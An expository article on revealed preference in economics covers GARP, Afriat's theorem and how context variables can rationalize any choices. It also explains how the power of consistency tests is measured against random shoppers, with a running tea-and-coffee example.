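# When adding context variables makes any behavior look rational

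## Revealed preference and what a context variable does to it

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring how people rank options from what they choose. By this method, someone who takes an apple when a pear is also on offer ranks the apple at least as high as the pear. Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938. Earlier economists had explained choice by utility, understood at first as a quantity of pleasure and later as only an ordering of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference by choice alone. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the test his idea provided. A fixed ranking rules out some combinations of choices, so economists can check whether any such ranking fits a person's record of choices.

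When choices fail the test, an analyst can easily explain the failure by supposing that something differed between them, such as the list of options, the season or the person's mood. Anything besides the option itself becomes a *context variable* once the analyst lets utility depend on it. Such differences are often real, as when people want more ice cream in July. But each added variable also allows some behavior that the test would have rejected, and with enough of them the test rejects nothing.

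### Choosing from a menu

The simplest setting has a finite set of options and no prices. A *menu* is any nonempty selection of those options, and a *choice function* specifies the one option the person picks from each menu. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call a choice function rationalizable if a single ranking of the options places the person's pick from each menu above everything else in that menu. To *rationalize* choices means finding such a ranking, or a utility function that gives higher numbers to higher-ranked options.

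Calling a person "rational" here means only that they behave as if they were maximizing something. Osborne and Rubinstein count a person who always picks whatever hurts most as rational. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who systematically minimizes their own happiness, perhaps by following a bad rule of thumb. A ranking fits this person's choices perfectly, but it is the exact reverse of what they want. In a milder case, someone receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would conclude that the chooser prefers candidate A. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind that causes choices or a summary of the choices themselves, but the calculations in the tests are the same on both views.

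A choice function is tested by a single rule, the *contraction condition*, which Amartya Sen called property alpha. It requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. If someone picks steak from steak, salmon and snails, they must also pick steak from steak and salmon. Anyone who always picks the highest option on a fixed ranking obeys this rule. Conversely, anyone who obeys the rule chooses as if from a fixed ranking. To construct the ranking, we offer the person every option, list their pick first, remove it, and repeat with the remaining options until none are left. The highest-ranked option on any menu was therefore once picked from a menu made up of that option and everything ranked below it. That menu contains every option on the current one, so the contraction condition requires the person to pick the same option again.

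With three options there are 24 possible choice functions (three possible picks from the full menu, two from each of the three pairs). Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six of them are rationalizable, so the theory excludes the other 18. This count depends on requiring the ranking to make the picked option the *unique* best one. If ties were allowed, a person indifferent among all the options could pick anything from any menu, and all 24 patterns would fit.

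### Purchases, budgets and GARP

A shopper's menu is a *budget*, the set of all bundles of goods that cost no more than the money available. If p is the list of prices and x is the list of quantities, the bundle costs p·x (price times quantity, added up over the goods). The data are a finite number of purchases, each with its prices. Economists usually assume that the money available equals what the shopper spent, an assumption that Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, calls questionable in some cases.

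A shopper buys only tea and coffee. On Monday, tea costs 1 per packet and coffee costs 2, and the shopper buys one packet of tea and two of coffee. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two packets of tea and one of coffee. On both days the shopper buys more of the more expensive drink and spends 5, when the other day's bundle would have cost only 4.

A purchased bundle is *directly revealed preferred* to any bundle that would have cost the same or less at that day's prices, and *strictly* so to any that would have cost less. The strict preference follows if more is better. On Monday the shopper bought (1, 2), but buying (2, 1) would have left 1 unspent, enough for another packet of tea. The shopper could therefore have bought (3, 1), which has more tea than (2, 1) and as much coffee. Since the shopper chose (1, 2) over (3, 1), and (3, 1) is better than (2, 1), (1, 2) must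 rank above (2, 1). Chaining direct comparisons gives *indirect* revealed preference, so if x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if one bundle is revealed preferred to a second, directly or through a chain of comparisons, the second must not be strictly revealed preferred to the first. The tea and coffee purchases violate GARP with a cycle of only two bundles, since each is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

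We need an assumption like "more is better" here, for the same reason that ties were a problem with menus. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant utility function makes every affordable bundle a best one, so it rationalizes every data set. The usual remedy is to require *local non-satiation*, which means that every bundle has a better one very close to it.

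### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite set of purchases, the following four conditions are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated preference ranking rationalizes the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

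In these inequalities, uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle bought in purchase t, and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money at that purchase. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t. The utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most this extra cost, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. Echenique describes the system as fitting the data to the first-order conditions of a maximum, which are the standard calculus conditions for the best affordable bundle.

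For the tea and coffee shopper, the extra cost is −1 in both directions, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no well-behaved utility function fits the shopper's choices.

When the numbers exist, they give a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all purchases t. At the bundle xₜ this minimum is uₜ because, by the inequalities, no other term is smaller. At any bundle that was affordable on occasion t, the term for that occasion is at most uₜ, so the minimum is too. Each purchase therefore has the highest utility of any bundle affordable at the time. The difficult part of the theorem is deriving the numbers from GARP, and Dziewulski and colleagues do this by defining each number from the ones before it.

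The "if and only if" makes GARP a complete test of utility maximization. If the data violate GARP, no well-behaved utility function fits them, and if they satisfy it, at least one does, so no other test of utility maximization can reject them. Dziewulski and colleagues therefore describe GARP as the *only* consequence of utility maximization. It also follows that assuming a concave and continuous utility function places no extra restriction on a finite set of purchases.

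Completeness holds only for the purchases observed so far, however, and the next one may create a cycle. Passing the test also doesn't identify a unique utility function, since many different ones usually fit the same purchases.

### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so even small mistakes can make a shopper fail. Afriat proposed measuring how much the comparisons must be relaxed to remove the contradiction. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, sets this out using a fraction e between 0 and 1. A purchased bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times the money spent. Setting e = 1 gives the ordinary test, and lower values drop comparisons in which the other bundle would have saved only a little money. The *Afriat efficiency index* is the largest e at which no violation remains.

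The tea and coffee shopper spent 5 each day and could have bought the other bundle for 4. As long as 5e is greater than 4, each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. At e = 4/5 both comparisons become ties, so the cycle has no strict link and GARP holds. The index is therefore 0.8, which can be read as the score of a shopper with a stable ranking who wastes up to a fifth of the budget.

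The imaginary shopper's index of 0.8 is slightly worse than any Varian calculated for 38 long-term patients at the Central Islip State Hospital. The patients earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and milk while experimenters halved and doubled the prices over seven weeks. Nine patients violated GARP. Eight of them scored 0.91 or higher, and the worst scored 0.81.

The analyst also has to decide how low a score on the index to tolerate. Varian tried a cutoff of 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons." With a cutoff of e = 0, every data set passes.

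### One label per choice

Now suppose utility u(x, c) depends on both the option x and a label c, such as the day of the week or the weather. This function gives a separate ranking of the options for each value of c, and the rankings can be unrelated. Choices can therefore contradict each other only when they share a label.

If every choice has its own label, no choice can contradict the theory. The shopper's two purchases can be labeled "Monday" and "Tuesday," with u equal to 1 for the bundle bought that day and 0 for every other bundle. Each purchase is then the best available given its label. The same method works for any purchases, however many there are.

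Each day's purchase can still be fitted if we require that more is better, a principle the utility function of ones and zeros ignores. A single purchase cannot form a cycle with itself, so by Afriat's theorem each day separately has a continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function that fits. In the example, let x₁ be tea and x₂ be coffee, and let Monday's utility be x₁^0.2 × x₂^0.8. The shopper then spends a fifth of the money on tea and the rest on coffee, which at Monday's prices buys exactly (1, 2). With the exponents swapped on Tuesday, the shopper buys (2, 1). These functions describe someone who favors coffee on Mondays and tea on Tuesdays. That may be true, but the purchases provide no evidence for it, because similar functions could have been found whatever the shopper did.

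Adding labels gradually reduces the number of pairs of choices that could conflict, until each choice has its own label and no pairs remain. Ten purchases under one label form 45 pairs. Dividing them evenly between two labels leaves 20 pairs, and dividing them evenly among five leaves only five.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, measure this loss by counting rankings. They allow the person several rankings and require only that each pick be the best on the menu according to one of them. One ranking per menu always suffices, but one per option is more economical and also works, since any pick can be explained by a ranking that puts it on top. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 rankings are enough for N options, and that the share of choice functions that need fewer shrinks to zero as N grows. An explanation that uses N − 1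 rankings is therefore uninformative, because almost any behavior needs about that many, while one that uses two rankings for twenty options is quite informative. They propose the smallest sufficient number as a gauge of how meaningful the explanation is, and admit that it is crude because it ignores how simple it is to state *when* each ranking applies.

### Three ways to add the variable

Analysts introduce the label in different ways, and the formula u(x, c) hides the differences.

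One way is to redescribe the option. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant hears that there is salmon or steak and orders salmon. The waiter comes back to say that there are also fried snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, and switches to steak. This breaks the contraction condition. Osborne and Rubinstein's repair is that steak from a kitchen that can do snails is a different dish from steak in a place that may not know how to cook. Split steak into "high quality" and "low quality," and one ranking fits: good steak, salmon, poor steak, snails, frog's legs. Only one dish has been split. Salmon is still salmon on both menus, so the new ranking still excludes things; a diner who took snails over salmon would contradict it. Had the repair split every dish by menu, no two menus would have an option in common and no choice could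 conflict with any other. (Sen's examples do similar work with manners in place of information.)

Alternatively, the options can stay the same while the ranking changes with some condition recorded in the data. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model choice from a pair consisting of a menu A and a frame f, such as the order of names on a ballot or the item a website marks as the default. If each frame triggers one ranking, the contraction condition must hold among menus that share a frame. Real behavior can violate this condition. Suppose a person looks only at the first two options in the fixed order x, y, z and picks the better one. The person likes z best and x least. From all three, the person picks y without looking at z. From y and z, the person picks z. The frame (a limit of two) is the same both times, so no single ranking for that frame fits both choices.

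Salant and Rubinstein also warn that some conditions are not frames. A matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not influenced by a frame, because the matches are different outcomes. This case belongs with the redescribed steak. No formula can distinguish frames from conditions that change the outcome, so someone has to judge whether a condition changes what the person gets.

The remaining possibility is a hidden state, a label missing from the data. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, argue that when two records show the same circumstances but different choices, the description has probably left out something in the environment or in the person. That inference is reasonable, but hidden states are dangerous because the analyst assigns them after seeing the choices and can always give two clashing choices different states. Salant and Rubinstein prove a version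 of this. If nobody observes the frames, some frame-dependent chooser could produce any list of which options a person sometimes picks from each menu.

Restrictions then have to come from outside the data, and even one that sounds severe may rule out little. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) study a consumer whose tastes may change in every period. If tastes for every good can shift, the model has as many free parameters as observations and fits any data. So they let tastes change for one good only, and only by adding a constant to that good's marginal utility (the value of one more unit). The model still fits any data set in which the quantity of that good is never the same twice.

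Suppose the shopper's taste for tea rises on Tuesday, so that the shopper would pay 1.5 more per packet than on Monday. Subtracting this from tea's price of 2 gives an effective price of 0.5. At the prices (0.5, 1), the Tuesday bundle costs 2 and the Monday bundle costs 2.5. The shopper could not have afforded the Monday bundle at these adjusted prices, so the choices no longer contradict each other. Any rise of more than 1 would have the same effect. Longer data sets still allow a limited test, because among periods in which the consumer bought the same amount of the taste-shifting good, purchases of the other goods must satisfy GARP. Adams and colleagues connect their result to an older theorem of Varian's about goods with unrecorded prices.

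### Falsifiable is a low bar

Alva and Doğan call a theory *falsifiable* if some observable pattern of choice is inconsistent with it. Utility maximization with a fixed ranking is falsifiable, as the tea and coffee purchases show, but it is no longer falsifiable if the ranking can vary with a context label and every choice has its own label.

But a theory can be falsifiable even though data are very unlikely to contradict it if it is false. *Power* is the probability that conflicting data would turn up if the theory were false, and it depends on the budgets as much as on the theory. If Tuesday's prices had been the same as Monday's and the shopper had more to spend, the two budget lines would never have crossed, and no choices that spent all the money on both days could have violated GARP. The actual budget lines cross at equal quantities of tea and coffee, but a shopper who picked a random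 point on each line would still violate GARP only one time in nine.

Adding goods usually weakens the GARP test further. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives a two-budget illustration in which 40/49 of all possible pairs of purchases, or about 82 percent, satisfy GARP. A third good raises the share to about 95 percent. In the paper's simulations with 24 goods and ten purchases, using price variation modeled on grocery scanner data, the share is 99.96 percent. GARP is still falsifiable in that setting, but hardly any random shopper would fail it.

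Random spending is only one way the theory could be false, though, and the test's power depends on the alternative. A shopper who always bought more of whichever drink was more expensive would fail the test on the Monday and Tuesday budgets every time.

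## How often random choice passes the test

Someone who spends money without ranking the options can still satisfy GARP by luck. To judge how informative a pass is, economists estimate how often such a person would pass on the same budgets. They usually assume the person spends all the money and is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line.

The economist Gary Becker described this shopper in 1962 to show that some of what economists attribute to rational choice follows from the budget alone. With 5 to spend, a random shopper buys 2.5 packets of tea on average when tea costs 1, and 1.25 packets when it costs 2. Average demand for tea falls as its price rises, even though the shopper has no preferences.

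Stephen Bronars introduced random choice as a benchmark in 1987. His method was still the most popular one when Crawford and De Rock (2013) described it in *Empirical Revealed Preference*. The analyst keeps the budgets that a real shopper faced, replaces the purchases with random ones, and calculates the probability that the result violates GARP. This probability is the test's *power against random choice*. With more than a few purchases, there are too many possible cycles to work through by hand, so a computer draws many random data sets and counts how many violate GARP.

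### The tea and coffee budgets

A random shopper violates GARP one time in nine on the tea and coffee budgets. Tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2 on Monday, the prices are swapped on Tuesday, and the shopper spends 5 each day. A violation requires each day's bundle to cost less than 5 at the other day's prices. Monday's budget line runs from no coffee to 2.5 packets, and it crosses Tuesday's line at 5/3 packets. Monday bundles with more coffee than that would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday. They occupy the last 5/6 of a packet, a third of the line. By symmetry, a third of Tuesday's bundles would have cost less than 5 on Monday. The chance of both is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the random shopper passes 89 percent of the time.

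Tolerating small violations makes passing even easier. If the analyst requires only an efficiency index of at least e, the dangerous part of each line shrinks from 1/3 to (2e − 1)/3. At e = 0.9 it is 4/15, and the random shopper passes about 93 percent of the time. At e = 0.5 everyone passes. So a finding that most people score above 0.9 means little until we know how many random shoppers would too.

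The formula also helps interpret a low score. Only 4 percent of random shoppers score below the original tea and coffee shopper's 0.8, so that shopper may well have followed some rule instead of choosing at random.

### Subtracting the area from the pass rate

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reviews several experiments with very different pass rates. Reinhard Sippel gave people 10 budgets over eight goods, and 57 percent of them violated GARP, though few did so severely. Philippe Février and Michael Visser used five budgets over six kinds of orange juice and found violations in 30 percent of subjects. Aurelio Mattei used 20 budgets over eight goods and found violations in fewer than 4 percent, but he counted only people whose efficiency index was below 0.95. In another experiment, even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently. We can't rank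 these groups by rationality from these figures, because the budgets and cutoffs differed.

In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed a correction for what he called area theories, which predict only that behavior will fall somewhere in a certain set. Utility maximization is one of them. A theory's *area* is the share of possible behavior that it allows. For the tea and coffee budgets, the area is 8/9, the same as the random shopper's chance of passing, because a uniformly random point lands in a region with probability equal to the region's share of the space. Selten's *predictive success* is the pass rate among real people minus the area.

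Suppose 100 people face the tea and coffee budgets and 92 of them pass. Predictive success is only 0.92 − 0.89 = 0.03, because random choices would pass 89% of the time. If 85 people had passed, it would have been −0.04, meaning that random shoppers would fit the theory better than the real ones. The measure approaches 1 only when nearly everyone passes a test that random choices would almost always fail.

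Even the predictive success of 0.03 could be due to chance. Crawford and De Rock note that the pass rate in a random sample has a sampling error, like the success rate in a series of independent trials. With 100 people and a pass rate of 0.92, the standard error is about 0.027, almost as large as the predictive success itself. Distinguishing 0.03 from zero at the 5 percent level would take roughly 300 people.

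Selten derived the subtraction from axioms, and as Crawford and De Rock note, other axioms would give other formulas, which can rank theories differently. Suppose a very strict theory has an area of 0.001 and a pass rate of 0.02. Subtraction slightly favors the theory above, 0.03 to 0.02. Dividing the pass rate by the area would favor the strict theory by 20 to 1, even though it is wrong about 98 percent of people.

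Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied Selten's measure to household data from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They worried that a high pass rate could be either a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any behavior passes. After accounting for the share of possible choices that would pass, they concluded that the method can lead economists "radically to reassess" how well the theory performs.

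### Why cycles become rare as goods are added

Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the area of GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, although one might expect a shopper choosing among more goods to make more mistakes. They start by rewriting revealed preference in terms of *budget shares*, the fractions of spending that go to each good.

Take any two purchases, i and j. For each good k, let ρₖ be its price at purchase i relative to its price at purchase j, with both prices measured as fractions of the money spent at the time. Let wₖ be the share of spending at purchase j that went to good k. Then bundle i is directly revealed preferred to bundle j exactly when

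ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + … + ρ_K w_K ≤ 1.

The left side is the average of the price ratios, weighted by Tuesday's budget shares. Monday's bundle is revealed preferred to Tuesday's if this average is at most 1. The ratios are 1/2 for tea and 2 for coffee, so an equal split gives 1.25, which is too high. The average is low enough only if at least two thirds of Tuesday's money went on tea. This holds for one third of all possible divisions of the budget, which matches the 1/3 found above by measuring the line.

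Every cycle contains at least one link of this demanding kind. Prices end a cycle where they started, so each good's ratios multiply to 1. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, so the plain averages along the cycle multiply to at least 1. Unless all prices moved in proportion, they multiply to more than 1, and some link must have a plain average above 1. That link can exist only if the shopper put extra money into the goods whose ratio was low.

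Random spending is often lopsided with two goods but rarely with 20, because the money is spread over more goods and the weighted average stays close to the unweighted one. Suppose we enlarge the example so that half the goods have tea's prices and half have coffee's, and keep everything else the same. To violate GARP, the random shopper still has to spend two thirds of Tuesday's money on the tea-like half and two thirds of Monday's on the coffee-like half.

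| Number of goods | Chance of a sufficiently lopsided division on one day | Chance of violating GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

Crawford and Tian's theorem covers any fixed number of purchases and cycles of every length. Its lower bound on the area is 1 − C·exp(−cK), where K is the number of goods, C is the number of possible cycles among the purchases, and c is a positive constant that depends on how prices vary. Checking longer cycles doesn't make the test much better at rejecting random choice, because they also need a demanding link and must satisfy several conditions at once.

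The theorem requires that price ratios stay within fixed limits as goods are added, and that relative prices keep varying enough that some link in each cycle has a plain average at least a fixed margin above 1. Without the second condition, prices could become nearly proportional, and the links would no longer be hard to satisfy.

The bound describes the limit and can be useless for small problems. With ten purchases there are about 1.1 million possible cycles, so C is huge and the bound is uninformative until the exponential term becomes very small. Crawford and Tian give a second proof using Afriat's inequalities. They show that the inequalities hold with slack when every weighted average equals its plain average, and that random spending seldom moves the weighted averages far enough from the plain ones to use up that slack. This proof replaces the 1.1 million with 90, but has a smaller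 constant in the exponent. Neither proof implies that every added good raises the area.

### What happens at supermarket prices

Crawford and Tian varied the numbers of goods and purchases in their simulations to see how quickly the area, or the share of random shoppers who pass, grows. They based the simulated prices on scanner data covering nearly a million transactions by 2,100 households in the Denver area from 1993 to 1995. With ten purchases, the area passes 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at 11. Doubling the number of purchases to 20 raises these thresholds only to 13 and 15 goods. With 50 purchases, the area reaches 0.95 at 20 goods, about nine more than with ten purchases.

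More similar prices make the test stricter because the budgets cross nearer the middle, where a random shopper is more likely to end up on the wrong side of both. With 25 purchases, halving the spread of prices raises the number of goods at which the area reaches 0.9 from 14 to 42.

But the violations found with similar prices are small. In the tea and coffee example, if the more expensive drink costs only 10 percent more than the other instead of twice as much, the random shopper violates GARP 23 percent of the time, up from 11 percent. The worst possible shopper wastes only about 9 percent of the money, though, so nobody fails with a cutoff of 0.9. With the original prices, the random shopper would fail at that cutoff 7 percent of the time. An experimenter who plans to forgive small mistakes therefore needs budgets that differ enough to make a mistake expensive.

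### Grouping the goods

Another way to recover a strict test is to assume more about preferences. Under *weak separability*, goods fall into groups, and the ranking of bundles within a group does not depend on the amounts of goods outside it. For example, a shopper's ranking of fruit would be the same however much soap they had. The purchases must then satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall, and each group has few enough goods that random choices still often produce cycles.

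Crawford and Tian tried this on their case of 24 goods and ten purchases, which GARP alone barely restricts. Dividing the goods into three groups of eight lowers the area from 0.9996 to 0.73, and dividing them into six groups of four lowers it to 0.07. The area falls largely because the shopper has to pass several tests. If a random shopper had an independent 0.9 chance of passing each of three group tests, the chance of passing all three would be 0.73.

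These areas for weak separability are upper bounds, because the full conditions are hard to compute and Crawford and Tian checked only some necessary ones. For *additive separability*, in which total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each group, they could check the exact conditions and found areas of 0.66 with three groups and 0.005 with six.

A random shopper hardly ever passes a test with an area of 0.005, but failing it is harder to interpret than failing GARP. A person with stable preferences may fail because the goods in one group affect the appeal of those in another. As Crawford and De Rock explain, purchases that satisfy GARP and fail only the stricter test violate the added restriction on preferences, not utility maximization itself.

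### Choosing the budgets

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the budgets and can choose ones that cross. In an experiment published in 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues drew the budget lines at random in advance and discarded those too close to the origin. Crawford and Tian extended this design to more goods. With 20 goods and 25 choices, its area is 0.60, compared with 0.99 for prices as spread out as those in the scanner data. A plain random design with half that spread does better still, with an area of 0.35.

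Other experimenters adapt the budgets to the subject's choices. After each choice, they set new prices and give the subject just enough money to afford the previous bundle again. Whatever the subject picks next is revealed preferred to the previous bundle, so half of a two-bundle cycle is already in place.

This works well on the tea and coffee prices. Suppose we set Tuesday's budget to exactly what the random shopper's Monday bundle costs at Tuesday's prices, instead of fixing it at 5. The shopper then violates GARP by picking any Tuesday bundle that would have cost less than 5 on Monday. The probability of a violation, averaged over Monday's possible picks, is 28 percent, compared with 11 percent for the fixed budgets.

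The adaptive design loses its advantage when there are more goods and prices vary widely. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods, it has an area of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for budgets drawn independently from the same price distribution. They attribute this to extreme prices, since a single one can push the next budget so far in or out that it barely crosses the earlier ones. They recommend the adaptive design only where prices vary little or the experimenter orders the budgets carefully.

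### More purchases, same goods

All of these results add goods while holding the number of purchases fixed. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) study the reverse case in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*. They prove that enough randomly drawn prices and incomes will reveal any departure from rationality above a chosen size.

Their consumer has a definite choice for every budget, possibly an irrational one, whereas Becker's may buy different things when the same budget comes up twice. They also assume that this choice changes smoothly, meaning that a small change in prices or income can change the purchases only by a limited amount, and that the analyst knows the limit. The analyst can then infer from an observation at one price roughly what the person would do at nearby prices. With enough observations, any smooth pattern of choice that fits the data must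 be close, on average, to the person's actual pattern. If the actual pattern is far from every rational one, no rational pattern can fit the data, and the person fails the revealed preference test.

How many purchases are enough depends heavily on the number of goods. Leaving out logarithms, the sample size that guarantees detection grows as (1/ε) to the power of the number of goods plus three, where ε is the smallest departure the analyst wants to catch. Halving ε multiplies this sample size by 32 with two goods, by 128 with four, and by about 134 million with 24. This is consistent with Crawford and Tian. Adding observations does restore the test's ability to reject, but the sample size that guarantees detection is impractically large for as many goods as a supermarket sells.

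A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Gauthier and colleagues simulated 500 consumers choosing among four goods, each departing from a rational pattern by a controlled amount. They estimated the smallest sample needed to detect the departure 90 percent of the time, and found that halving the departure raised it by only about 37 percent. Prices in the simulation varied more than in most real data, which favored the test. They also describe their theorems as existence results, not yet procedures an analyst can apply. In practice, nobody is likely to know the limit on how fast a person's purchases can change.

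### Which random shopper?

Uniform spending is a convenient assumption, but no one has shown that irrational people spend that way. Crawford and De Rock note that there are many alternatives to rational choice and "no obvious benchmark" among them. The choice of benchmark can change the result a lot.

Suppose the random shopper instead picks tea's share of the packets in the basket, with every share from none to all equally likely, and then buys as much of that mixture as 5 will pay for. A Monday bundle would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday whenever it has more coffee than tea, which now happens half the time. A Tuesday bundle is equally likely to have cost less than 5 on Monday, and a GARP violation requires both. The chance of a violation is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, more than twice the figure for uniform spending, even though both shoppers choose at random and face the same budgets.

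The difference grows with the number of goods. In the enlarged example with tea-like and coffee-like goods, violations fell to 0.4 percent with 20 goods under uniform spending. With random proportions, the figure stays at 25 percent however many goods there are, because by symmetry each basket is as likely to lean one way as the other. The violations do get smaller, though. With a cutoff of 0.9, the share of random shoppers who fail drops from 18 percent with two goods to 6 percent with 20. Crawford and Tian's theorem is about uniform budget shares, and this example shows that its conclusion need not hold for other kinds of random behavior.

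Andreoni and colleagues suggest building the benchmark from real choices. For each budget, the analyst draws at random from the choices subjects made on that budget. This creates artificial subjects whose individual choices are realistic but unconnected from one budget to the next. In an experiment on generosity by Andreoni and John Miller, people divided money between themselves and a partner, and their choices clustered around a few patterns such as equal division. Many of the choices lay near the points where the budgets crossed, and a small change there can produce a violation. Fewer than 10 percent of subjects violated GARP, but Andreoni and colleagues still consider the design efficient because the budgets crossed where people tended to choose.

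Drawing from real choices also has a weakness, because the artificial choices keep some of the order in the subjects' behavior. If all the subjects had the same stable ranking, every artificial person would have it too, and none would violate GARP. The analyst would then measure zero power, even on budgets where a uniformly random shopper would often fail.

Crawford and De Rock also describe a measure that doesn't need a random shopper, the *Afriat Power Index*, which Andreoni and colleagues devised for people who pass. It measures how much the budgets would have to change to produce a violation. Someone who buys three teas and one coffee on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, satisfies GARP. Each bundle would have cost 7 on the other day, so the budgets would have to grow by 40 percent before the two choices could conflict. Someone with the same budgets who buys 1.7 teas and 1.65 coffees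 on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, also passes but comes much closer to failing, because an increase of 1 percent would be enough.

### Making random behavior the null hypothesis

Power and predictive success describe a test or a group of people, so they can't be used to judge whether a particular person's purchases are better than random. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, designed a statistical test for that question. The analyst assumes that the person chose at random and rejects that assumption only if the purchases are unusually consistent.

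In this test, a random consumer draws the proportions of each basket from some fixed distribution, regardless of prices or income. The distribution can be anything, which avoids the arbitrary choice of a uniform one. If a person chooses this way, the proportions from one day could just as easily have occurred on another. So the analyst keeps the budgets fixed, shuffles the proportions among them, scales each basket to cost what the person spent that day, and recalculates the efficiency index. The p-value is the share of all shufflings, including the original order, that score at least as high as the real data.

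In one example, nine purchases of two goods violate GARP slightly and score 0.984. There are 362,880 ways to order nine baskets, and 2.49 percent of them score at least as well. The data therefore count as evidence against random choice at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. Comparing the score with those of the reorderings gives each person a cutoff suited to their own budgets, instead of the usual 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

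The test needs at least four purchases, which have 24 possible orders, to reach the 5 percent level. With two purchases, even a perfectly consistent shopper could not get a p-value below 1/2. Our tea and coffee shopper has only two baskets to shuffle, and swapping them raises the index from 0.8 to 1, so the p-value is 1.

In simulations of people who came within 1 percent of full efficiency, Cherchye and colleagues' test rejected random choice at the 5 percent level for 63 percent of those with ten purchases of two goods, and for nearly all of those with ten purchases of four or more. The test's power thus rose with the number of goods, whereas in Crawford and Tian's simulations power fell. Crawford and Tian measure how often a random shopper violates GARP at all. Cherchye and colleagues measure how often a nearly consistent person outscores shuffled versions of the same baskets, which requires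 only a small difference in the index. Shuffling also preserves proportions of packets rather than budget shares, which probably explains some of the contrast.

Among real people, the test rejected random choice much more often in a laboratory experiment than in data on food purchases. In the experiment, 76 subjects each made 50 choices about sharing money with another person, and the test rejected random choice at the 1 percent level for 72 percent of them. Cherchye and colleagues also applied the test to two years of food purchases by 494 shoppers, covering 430 goods and grouped into at most 26 four-week periods. About 84 percent of these shoppers violated GARP, but their median efficiency index was 0.97, which looks like good evidence for utility maximization by the customary cutoffs. The permutation test rejected random choice for only 10 percent of them at the 1 percent level, and for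 40 percent at the 10 percent level.

Shoppers who could not be distinguished from random ones may still have had stable preferences. Someone who always buys cereal and milk in the same proportion is maximizing a utility function, but shuffling identical proportions changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues also imagine a household where a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob does the week's shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob always buys the reverse. Both are consistent, but the household exactly fits the definition of a random consumer. Recording who shopped each week would reveal the pattern in its purchases.

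Finally, Cherchye and colleagues tested a stricter theory on the same food data. They assumed *quasi-linear* utility, in which money left over for other things adds to utility at a constant rate, so a richer shopper facing the same prices buys no more food. The median fit index fell from 0.97 to 0.84. But shuffled baskets fitted the stricter theory worse too, and the test rejected random choice at the 1 percent level for 24 percent of shoppers, up from 10 percent. For many of these shoppers, a score of 0.84 on the stricter theory was therefore stronger evidence of orderly choice than 0.97 on the original one.

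## A good or household trait that nobody recorded

Supermarket records cover grocery spending but not rent, vacations, or savings. Economists therefore usually apply GARP to only part of a budget. Varian (1988) showed in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* that when one good is missing from the data, utility maximization implies almost nothing about the recorded goods unless the analyst assumes something about the missing one.

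The tea and coffee purchases come from Varian's numerical example, which also includes a third good. Suppose the third good is cookies, and the shopper bought one packet on Monday and two on Tuesday, but nobody recorded the price. If a packet cost q on Monday, Monday's full basket cost 5 + q, and Tuesday's basket would have cost 4 + 2q at Monday's prices. If q was above 1, the shopper could not have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday's budget, so they did not reject it on Monday and the contradiction disappears. The cookie price on Tuesday doesn't matter, because Monday's basket would have been cheaper that day regardless.

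### A known quantity and an unknown price

Varian's first theorem generalizes this repair. If the analyst knows the quantity z of the extra good for every purchase but not its price, GARP restricts only purchases with the same z. If z is different every time, any purchases of the other goods are consistent with utility maximization.

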